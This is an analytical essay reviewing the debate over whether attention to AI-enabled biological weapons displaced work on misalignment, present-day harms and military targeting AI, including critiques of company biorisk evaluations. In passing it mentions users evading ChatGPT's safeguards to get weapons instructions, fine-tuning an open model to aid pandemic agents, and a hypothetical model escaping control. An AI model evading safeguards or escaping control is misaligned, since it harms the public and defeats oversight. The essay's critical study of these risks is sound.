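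Nielsen's argument also counts against the biological safeguards in today's chatbots, and he explicitly rejects the summary that he is worried about misuse. Refusals and filters protect one company's model, and other people can build or modify a model without them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for generating pandemic agents. Nielsen would rather people built up governance and defences across society, outside the AI companies. If he is right, alignment research and chatbot filters have both received too much of the attention.

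The obvious objection is that companies may build superintelligence whether or not anyone works on alignment. If they do, giving up alignment research would leave the world with the same dangerous capabilities and less control over them. Nielsen accepts that control might be useful, but he thinks a great deal of alignment work speeds up AI development enough to make things worse. He does not estimate the speed-up, and writes that he desperately hopes he is wrong. He also does not estimate how many alignment researchers would otherwise have worked on governance or defences. His claim that alignment research displaces such work therefore lacks the same evidence as the claim that the focus on biological weapons displaced misalignment research.

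### What policymakers hear

If policymakers think the problem is bad users, the natural response is to keep powerful AI in trustworthy hands. A government might screen customers, guard models against theft and help its own companies stay ahead of hostile countries. According to MIRI, none of this would prevent loss of control, because a superintelligence would be just as deadly if trustworthy people built it first. A race to build it before a rival does could make matters worse.

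The evidence that policymakers do see the problem this way is weak. In the CSIS piece, Carter Musheno, an intern, writes that they are increasingly aware of misuse and less aware of misalignment, but gives no survey or other data to support this. *The bottleneck is political will not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about the problem. That is the author's guess, and these policymakers may not have had a serious conversation about bioweapons either.

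A critic of AI regulation makes a similar observation. According to Hyperdimensional's *AI biorisk a dose of reality*, the threat of AI-enabled bioweapons has captured federal policymakers' attention, and President Biden's executive order focused heavily on biological and chemical weapons. The article objects to the use of this threat to argue for controls on open-source AI, so it doesn't support the idea that loss of control deserved the time instead. The order also covered self-replication.

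Even if policymakers know more about misuse than about misalignment, alignment researchers would still have to show that hearing about weapons caused the difference. Officials might have struggled just as much to understand misalignment if nobody had ever mentioned weapons, because a model with unintended goals is a less familiar idea than a terrorist with a virus.

### Who says so outright

Few alignment researchers have explicitly said that advocates talked about weapons because they were a more acceptable argument than AI takeover. Stein-Perlman, METR and CSIS say that other problems are harder or more neglected, which is a different claim. Shlegeris's warning about overinvesting in technical fixes for misuse concerned misuse by powerful people, not misalignment.

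Nate Soares of MIRI states this objection most clearly in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He describes years of watching friends in policy "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists". As far as he and Yudkowsky can tell, this has achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. They accept that bioterrorism is a real problem and that its remedies overlap a little with those for superintelligence, but they think the overlap is far too small for governments to arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident. They also expect listeners to notice when a speaker's stated worry is not their main one.

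Soares (2025) is harsher in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay addressed to his own community. He calls such communication cowardly and says it is useless at best, because it does not focus attention on the real problems. One example he gives in a comment under the essay is a person who fears superintelligence but says only that everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons.

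These passages support part of the argument about policymakers, because they are first-hand testimony that some advocates talked about bioterrorism instead of what worried them most. They do not show how common this was, and bioterrorism was only one of several substitutes. Soares also lists job losses, deepfakes and data centres' water use.

Soares's best anecdote does not quite fit the argument either. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping people out, which he thought could begin within three years. On the companion page, the official gives much the same answer to guests who bring up AI-assisted terrorists. If both versions describe one dinner, biology may not have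 come up. In either version, the official had heard plenty about weapons and did not think the problem was bad users.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, Akash describes 50 to 70 meetings he held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. He included loss of control in a longer list of risks but rarely made it his main point, and he said he would emphasize it more if he did it again. He was surprised by how strongly the AI safety community in Washington discouraged people from saying directly what they believed. In the comments, he recalled that his list probably drew on an overview with some risks that feel "less speculative", such as malicious use, and others that people see as more speculative, such as rogue AI.

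This confirms that at least one advocate played down loss of control, and it hints that misuse seemed the safer subject. But Akash does not say that he led with bioweapons, or that the staffers came away thinking about malicious users. Most had no firm views on AI risk. Some told him that they already worried about AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and were glad that somebody was working on it, but they had no plans to do so themselves. Akash also learned how rarely Congress passes anything. The outcome might well have been the same if he had talked only about loss of control.

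Others also complain that attention has been diverted, but they don't blame the focus on biology. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the community has spent a decade finding alternatives to telling lawmakers about the risk of extinction. He names technical work, such as testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and campaigns on "current issues". ControlAI itself used to campaign on deepfakes. Since changing course, it has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, and 112 have backed its campaign.

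If lawmakers will listen to blunt warnings, the cautious advocates of 2023 may have wasted an opportunity. But a commenter on Alfour's essay was unimpressed by the total of 112. He counted only 35 of them in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. He looked up five of those and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour replied that the experts had told him politicians could not hear about extinction at all, and that the experts were wrong.

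Bluntness might still have failed in 2023. Soares advised friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be far more explicit about extinction. They didn't take the advice, and legislators weakened the bill before the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that the mild language had hidden the reason for the bill, so opponents took it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He admits that the veto fits both interpretations. The drafter warmed to the direct approach after seeing who endorsed the book, but points out that its success in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

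The general public may be harder to persuade than lawmakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners talked more about existential risk over the same period. Many other things could have changed people's minds, so the fall does not show that the warnings backfired. But it gives some reason to doubt that the public would be much more worried about loss of control today if advocates had never mentioned bioweapons.

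## The objection from AI ethics scholars: documented harms were pushed aside

AI ethics scholars object that concern about the harm AI might do one day has drawn attention away from the harm it already does. Most of them blame talk of human extinction and say little or nothing about biological weapons. The clearest exception is *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal.

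Some AI ethics scholars argue that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on CBRN weapons, a danger they call hypothetical, and neglected how armed forces already use AI, such as to watch people and choose targets. They object to the focus on CBRN weapons as a whole and do not single out biological weapons.

### How the rules missed military uses

According to Khlaaf and colleagues, fear of CBRN weapons led to two main policy ideas. One was to monitor models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did, and the other was to limit the publication of model weights. Both suit a danger that comes from a few very capable models, because regulators can measure computing power and companies can keep weights private.

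Neither the order's reporting threshold nor restricting access to model weights does much about military uses. Almost no model in 2024 exceeded the threshold, so armed forces could use the models then available without anyone having to report them. Developers can also match a large model's performance with a smaller one, or build a small one for a single military task. Restricting access to the weights fails because an attacker who sends a model enough questions through its ordinary interface can recover pieces of its training data, or use the answers to train a copy.

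Khlaaf and colleagues fear that an adversary could use the personal data in a commercial model to work out whom to watch or attack. AI companies train models on text and images that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Much of this material describes private people, and intelligence services want it too. The researchers know of no reliable way to prevent such use, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" somebody's data can even help an attacker reconstruct it. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, and perhaps to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether.

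Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that when OpenAI published the weights of a model in 2025, it wrote that it had removed harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Personal data would probably be much harder to remove, because names and faces appear nearly everywhere on the web, while dangerous virology makes up a small part of it.

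The argument about thresholds is weaker than it looks. If almost no model exceeded the threshold, the order also left out the biological risks of almost every model, so it gave armies no special exemption. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because companies with models above it only had to report on their models and tests. An army could still have used a reported model to choose targets. Preventing that would take a rule about military use, and Khlaaf and colleagues would need to show that worry about CBRN weapons stopped somebody from writing one.

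One of their examples about personal data also proves less than they need. Somebody connected a face-recognition service to a language model. The service found web pages about a stranger, and the model worked out the stranger's name and job. This shows how easily a commercial model can help identify people. But the details came from the web pages, so the method would still work if the developer had removed all personal data from the model's training set.

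### Gaza and Iran

The paper's examples of real harm come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used three AI systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, to help choose targets. Khlaaf and colleagues write that all three depended on personal data, made error-prone predictions and contributed to a significant civilian death toll.

The authors also state that none of the three systems is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT. They present the systems as a precedent for what could happen if armies used foundation models in the same way. Rules for large commercial models would therefore not have covered the Gaza systems, whichever dangers legislators had in mind.

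The paper's evidence on foundation models themselves was mostly sales pitches in 2024. Microsoft had proposed that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help Pentagon computers recognise conditions on a battlefield. Primer, a defence contractor, advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. At that point, deaths caused by foundation models in targeting were largely a forecast, much like deaths caused by AI-enabled bioweapons.

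In February 2025, Khlaaf called an Associated Press investigation the first confirmation that commercial AI models were directly involved in warfare (AI Now Institute, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, 2025). In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she described how Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic. One model apparently translated a word for a payment as "payload", which put people on a target list, though somebody caught the mistake.

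The US used language models in targeting on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and that AI tools helped generate and rank them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, doubt that anyone can properly check targets at that pace.

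It is still hard to say which deaths AI caused. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that nobody had established whether AI played a part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 160 civilians. Airwars, which investigates civilian casualties, looked into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom a US airstrike killed in Iraq in February 2024. An American official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. The military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a given strike.

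Supporters of these tools expect them to save lives. Harvard's Belfer Center considers it plausible that AI will make targeting more accurate and reduce accidental harm to civilians, partly by detecting civilians and pausing an attack. Shoker and Dorsey answer that public evidence for such benefits is poor. "Documented harm" therefore fits a wrongful arrest after a false face match better than most airstrikes, where investigators can count the dead but often cannot tell what the software contributed.

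### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask instead who gets to decide how safe is safe enough. They start from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how often something will go wrong and how many people will die, and left it to a democratic society to decide how much of that to tolerate. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

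Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both jobs. In their safety frameworks, the companies promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not explain how the public agreed to that standard, and they often do not define the term. Anthropic's first policy set a rough minimum of thousands of deaths, but Anthropic chose the figure itself, and a targeting tool that wrongly killed a few hundred people would fall below it.

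The paper also argues that AI companies use terms from safety engineering but have changed their meaning. In the nuclear industry, a safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies apply the term to general claims, such as that a model will not undermine their safety measures. A model could meet that claim and still be unfit for a particular use, such as translating Arabic.

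Governments have sometimes invited companies into this role. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes US military contracts under which AI companies were to forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf called the reasoning behind the contracts dubious and dangerous.

*Safety Co-Option* is about AI in defence and critical infrastructure, not biological weapons. It blames the lower standards on the supposed arms race with China and speculation about existential risk. Its argument about who decides still applies to biology, since companies also chose their own thresholds for dangerous help with pathogens. But that argument supports letting the public set those thresholds, and the public might well choose stricter ones.

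### The wider complaint about extinction

In the 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the broader case for focusing on existing harms over fears of human extinction. They listed harms from AI products already on sale, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their staff. Safety work itself causes some of the harm, because companies hire contractors to do the often traumatic work of labeling disturbing material so that models can learn to avoid producing it.

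Bender and Hanna accuse AI companies of using poor research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. In their view, a language model produces fluent text without understanding it, so fears of all-powerful machines going rogue are fantasy.

The article does not mention biological weapons. It mentions pandemics once, because the extinction statement it criticises compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its main argument also applies poorly to biology, because a model can give dangerous instructions without understanding virology, just as a textbook can. The article's criticism of tests that do not measure what they are supposed to measure applies better, including to the MIT students' exercise with chatbots.

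In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from immediate threats. One of their examples is a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. Another is a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. But they also want people to take existential risk seriously, alongside these harms.

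Jecker and colleagues include biological weapons, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, in a list of dangers other than AI that discussions of AI risk usually ignore. They think biological weapons get too little attention in those discussions.

Most of the newer statements also concern something other than biology. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI. Khlaaf objected to the attention paid to the "red lines" that Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon. She argued that these obscured the more basic problem that generative AI makes too many errors to be used for targeting, with or without a person in charge. Shoker and Dorsey make a similar complaint about red lines but also discuss CBRN weapons.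 They point to Illinois bill SB315, which would require companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", and write that such frameworks have prioritised cyberattacks and CBRN weapons and left out military decision support.

| Source | Main distraction, according to the authors | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American (2023) | Human extinction | Not mentioned |
| Khlaaf and colleagues (2024) | CBRN weapons | Part of CBRN |
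| Jecker and colleagues (2024) | Existential risk from AI | Listed as a neglected danger other than AI |
| Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) | Existential risk and an arms race | Not the subject |
| Khlaaf (2026) | Companies' red lines | Not mentioned |
| Shoker and Dorsey (2026) | Red lines, and laws that put cyberattacks and CBRN first | Part of CBRN |

The four sources on military AI describe much the same neglected problem but attribute the neglect to different distractions. This is some reason to doubt that any one distraction is the main cause. Targeting software might be just as neglected if CBRN weapons were dropped from the agenda.

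### Is the biological risk only hypothetical?

The risk is hypothetical in that no known biological attack has depended on an AI model. Khlaaf and colleagues also had good reason for doubt in October 2024, given the results of the RAND and OpenAI experiments.

The word is harder to defend now that models can beat most expert virologists on a written test, even though the evidence about novices remains weak. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped what may have been real attempts to build biological weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. This is a company's account of its own success, and the users may have had innocent reasons. Still, the debate is no longer only about what someone might ask a chatbot, because some users appear to have tried.

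Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known ones. These were designs on a computer, and nobody had to show that they could make or release the chemicals.

Khlaaf has continued to criticise weapons safeguards, and in October 2025 she called Anthropic's filter for nuclear weapons "security theater", as AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports. She reasoned that if the model never saw nuclear secrets in training, the filter has nothing to hold back. Her argument is less convincing for biology, where scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge in open journals.

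Her co-author, Myers West, seems to want more testing for weapons risks. After NBC News reported that users could get weapons instructions by evading ChatGPT's safeguards, Myers West said the failure showed why companies need "robust pre-deployment testing", according to the AI Now Institute. So someone can think both that the debate has focused too much on CBRN weapons and that companies test for them too poorly.

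### Would governments have regulated these harms otherwise?

Khlaaf and colleagues write that policymakers may have left out surveillance and targeting as a concession on regulation, or may simply not have considered these uses. Either explanation could be true even if the focus on biological weapons did not displace other concerns.

For military AI, a separate political choice explains most of the gap. Governments know about the problem, but some of the most powerful do not want the rules. Diplomats already discuss military AI in dedicated forums, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is a briefing for Geneva talks requested by the UN General Assembly. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit on military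 AI in Spain, although the United States had signed an earlier one in Seoul in 2024. The title of The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) gives one likely reason.

The US government has also cut back protections that had nothing to do with AI companies' priorities. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had described safety and legal practices as operational risks. Officials with that attitude would probably have resisted limits on targeting software even if nobody had worried about AI and pathogens.

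The timing suggests the same conclusion. Military use of language models grew after President Trump rescinded the computing thresholds that Khlaaf and colleagues blamed, and no federal limits on targeting replaced them.

The case for displacement is stronger for the laws that cover AI companies. Shoker and Dorsey observe that bills such as the one in Illinois build on voluntary commitments that the companies made under Biden. The companies may have had their own reasons for choosing the risks named in those commitments, but their list could still have lasting effects. Drafters tend to copy existing categories, so a topic missing from the first list can be missing from every later one.

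Even so, a state legislature has little power over how the Pentagon chooses targets. Illinois could perhaps require a company to test a model sold for this purpose, but a useful test would involve officers working under time pressure with military data, which the company may not have. Legislators might therefore have left targeting out of any bill.

Narrow lists also exclude dangers other than present-day harms. Time's *Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* argues that companies focus on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. If a list can leave out sarin, which Aum Shinrikyo used, its gaps do not show a preference for speculative risks over real ones.

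Personal data is a mixed case. In February 2024, a few months after the order with the computing thresholds, Biden signed another that restricted sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to hostile countries. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the order did not cover models trained on such data. The administration was able to deal with both subjects. It may have left out models because, as they also describe, nobody knows how to reliably remove a person's data from a finished model.

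Trump's repeal of the 2023 order ended its provisions on bias and discrimination as well as those on biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute later dropped bias from its remit, but it did so when the government changed its view of what the institute was for.

Some specialists cover both subjects: *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) gives military AI a section alongside chemical and biological weapons. Campaigners also continue to press the issue. In 2026 more than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, demanded an immediate halt to AI in targeting, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. The refusals in Spain suggest that officials heard the campaigners and disagreed, although officials' attention to bioweapons may have made it harder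 for campaigners to be heard.

### Severity against frequency

The usual reply to AI ethics scholars is that a harm that has not happened yet can still deserve priority if it would be severe enough. A false face match can ruin one person's life, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and waiting for documented cases would mean acting only after one had begun.

Jecker and colleagues answer that nobody knows the odds. Insurers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past strikes, but there have been no AI takeovers to base an estimate on. Without such a record, a frightening story can make a remote danger seem more likely than it is. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, compare the reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite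 loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem, whatever the evidence about those problems.

Both answers are weaker against biological misuse. Natural pandemics happen regularly, and Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons, so forecasters have past cases to start from. The loss would also be finite. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, halving its probability halves the expected deaths. Better evidence can therefore raise or lower the priority of the risk. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI less capable than superintelligence could cause "massive death".

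Some of the criticism concerns longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Jecker and colleagues object, for example, that people who never exist are not wronged by not existing. This objection has little bearing on an engineered pandemic, because its victims would be people alive today.

Starr's work gives the scholars a better answer. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that he distinguished societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a given year. Suppose AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Suppose also that a faulty targeting system kills 1,000 civilians a year in a territory of two million. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

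| | Expected deaths a year | People at risk | Deaths a year per million people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10,000 | 8 billion | 1.25 |
| Targeting system | 1,000 | 2 million | 500 |

The pandemic causes ten times as many expected deaths as the targeting system, but a resident of the territory runs 400 times the risk of dying. The resident's risk would exceed the limit of 100 per million that Starr recommended for nuclear power, while the pandemic risk would fall far below it. A policy based only on expected deaths would put the pandemic first and could leave the residents with a risk above that limit.

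According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies weigh both kinds of risk, while autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to societal risk. That view supports the scholars' demand that the public have a say. It does not show that present-day harms should come first, because a democracy that weighs both kinds of risk will still spend heavily on preventing rare disasters. A count of expected deaths also leaves out a pandemic's other possible effects, such as overwhelmed hospitals and disrupted food supplies.

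Anyone who ranks risks by the worst they could do would have to put the use of AI in nuclear command systems near the top, along with biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which ordinary language models often made decisions that escalated a conflict, and they warn about what this could mean between nuclear-armed countries. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) counts military AI among the gravest threats to humanity and considers its use in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term danger.

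## The claim that biological misuse suits AI companies because it can be measured

The complaint that companies set their own safety standards leads to a more suspicious one, that they put biological misuse first because it is a convenient risk to worry about. Critics tend to make this charge in pieces. Put together, it consists of five claims:

1. Companies can test for the risk and publish a score.
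2. If an attack happens, people will blame the attacker.
3. Companies can add the safeguards to a product they have already built.
4. The harm lies in the future, so companies owe nobody compensation.
5. The risk is an argument against rivals that publish their models' weights.

All five could be true even if no company chose the risk for these reasons. A risk can be useful to a company and still worry people who gain nothing from it. For convenience to explain why biology came first, biology must also be more convenient than misalignment and present-day harms, and it only sometimes is.

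### How closely the tests resemble an attack

Whether the risk can be measured depends on what counts as a measurement. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a range of possible tests. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. He wants to detect whether an AI model can guide a person with a college education, but no relevant expertise, to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. As an example, he suggests a chance above 10% for someone with about $50,000 and six months.

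The most direct test would be to recruit such people, give half of them the AI model, and ask everyone to make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. The next best is laboratory work that resembles the hardest parts of the job but uses something harmless. Karnofsky also suggests letting participants consult a human expert, standing in for a future AI model. This would show where in the process advice helps most, and whether an adviser makes much difference. Most tests in 2024 were of the kind that is easiest to run, in which testers ask a model questions about biology or chemistry and mark the answers.

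Cheap question-and-answer tests provide better evidence that a model is not dangerous than that it is. Answering questions is easier than advising someone through a whole project, so a model that answers badly is probably not dangerous, but one that answers well may still be unable to give that advice. Even a low score can mislead if the testers did not know how to draw out the model's full ability, and a high score may mean that the model had memorised the answers.

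Researchers have tested models from 2025 in three ways. SecureBio asked them virology questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results of Active Site's laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

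| Test, from most to least realistic | Result with models from 2025 |
|---|---|
| People try to make and release a weapon | Nobody can run this test |
| Novices do comparable but harmless laboratory work | No significant advantage over the internet alone (Hong and colleagues) |
| People write a plan for acquiring a weapon | Much higher scores with Claude than with the internet alone (Anthropic) |
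| Models answer questions about virology | OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists (SecureBio) |

Cheaper tests tend to give more alarming results. A company that relies on them will therefore probably get a high score, but a high score is only weak evidence that an attack is likely.

### What companies were testing

The research group Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the published sets, so these sets could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

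Some of the questions also represented real work poorly. In one set, the model had to find errors that the writers had inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought much better of SecureBio's virology test, which covers practical problems and is so hard that experts averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

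For many of the other tests, the companies published too little for outsiders to judge. Anthropic, which published the most, said that one planning trial would indicate significant additional risk if people using the model scored five times as high as people using the internet. The internet group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic did not explain what the maximum score was or why it had chosen five times. Companies have good reason to keep some details of weapons tests secret, but knowing the scale probably would not help a terrorist.

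Peppin and colleagues had also noticed that three of the four earlier studies they compared involved the same outside contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so the results were less independent than they looked. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with the later steps of an attack, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, and they wanted researchers to study the whole process. They still wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk.

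Ho and Berg agreed that the tests were weak evidence that chatbots could help amateurs build weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on its ASL-3 safeguards because the tests could not rule the danger out. This is reasonable as a precaution, but it means Anthropic acted because it could not measure the risk well enough. That fits badly with the idea that companies chose biology because its risks can be measured.

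### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues came closest to Karnofsky's ideal. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on harmless tasks that modelled making a virus.

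Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. AI may also have helped people get further through the tasks, since the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

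The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is still evidence against the most dramatic predictions, in which a mid-2025 chatbot turns an ordinary student into a competent virologist.

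The participants' opinions suggest why good exam results did not carry over. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the hardest task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a novice may not know enough to notice.

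The trial's figures could be too high or too low for a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But newer models and more practised users might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. An earlier pilot by Anthropic also found no advantage from AI, but it involved only eight people and simple tasks, and everyone did surprisingly well.

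A trial like this is also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. A company that wants evidence before each release will have to rely mostly on questions and planning exercises, whatever it thinks of their quality. Ho and Berg suggested running more thorough trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model.

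### What makes a test useful

Richard Ngo, who argued against separating misuse from misalignment, also worried in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (Ngo, 2024) that people run many safety tests just because they feel they must do something. He proposed four criteria for judging such tests. Testers should be able to rigorously measure the ability being tested. The test should be informative across a wide range of ability, not just near one threshold. The ability should be one that clearly worries people. Testers should also know what they would do about a bad result.

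The usual biological tests do badly on the first two. For Ngo, a rigorous test must, among other things, be simple enough for onlookers to see that its designers did not rig the result. An unexplained fivefold threshold doesn't meet that standard. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test no longer shows how fast the danger is growing.

Biology does much better on the other two. An engineered pandemic would obviously be bad, and companies have attached safeguards to their biological thresholds. Ngo thought that fears of hacking and deception were widely shared, but that tests of whether AI can automate AI research would alarm only people who already feared an AI catastrophe. One reader, Daniel_Eth, disagreed. He argued that most people reject fears of an AI catastrophe because they sound like science fiction, and that AI visibly doing its own research would make them sound less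 so.

So the real advantage of biological misuse over loss of control may be that people find it easy to understand and know roughly what to do about it. Many present-day harms are easier to measure than biological misuse, and a company that only wanted a measurable risk would have done better to focus on discrimination. A test for racial bias, like the GPT-4 study of medical advice, only requires changing the patient's race.

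### Blame and compensation

A bad score for discrimination would be more awkward for a company than a bad score for biological misuse, because it might mean the product had already harmed people. Some of them could sue, and regulators could ask for refunds or fines. Nobody can yet claim damages for an AI-assisted pandemic. This part of the charge is correct about the effect, and Karnofsky more or less concedes that thresholds are the wrong tool for much present-day harm. He thinks they suit a small number of sudden catastrophes, and that the best way to handle risks that build up through many small incidents may be to notice the incidents and react.

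But the same point applies to loss of control, which has no victims to compensate either. It could help explain why companies prefer talking about catastrophes to talking about wrongful arrests, but it cannot explain why they would prefer biological weapons to misalignment.

Biological misuse and misalignment do differ in who would be blamed. A company could point to the terrorist after a biological attack, but if a model escaped and did damage, there would be no outside criminal and its developer would be the obvious culprit.

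This may not protect the company much, because people often blame whoever supplied the means as well as whoever used them. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in the 1990s Senator Dianne Feinstein, worried about another bombing, tried to make it illegal to publish bomb recipes on the internet. A company that has published tests showing it could not rule out dangerous help from its model would also find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

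Some of the most vocal researchers on biological risk want developers to pay for it. Staff at SecureBio proposed making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, if their models were involved in a catastrophe, and requiring them to carry insurance. Readers discussed the proposal in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a critique of biological risk research by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. If companies had promoted this risk to avoid responsibility, the proposal would be an unwelcome result.

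### Adding safeguards to a finished model

Companies can address biological misuse by adding refusals and filters to a nearly finished model, but they have no comparable remedy for misalignment. Work on biological misuse therefore fits more easily into a company's release schedule.

One critic argued in 2026 that safety research in general drifts towards this kind of work. On this account, researchers start from the danger of superintelligence, decide that alignment is the most important problem, and practise on today's models. They end up testing and monitoring chatbots, which AI companies would have to do anyway before selling them. The critic compared this to charities that fear rogue self-driving cars and pay to make current ones safer, which is useful but mainly puts more self-driving cars on the road.

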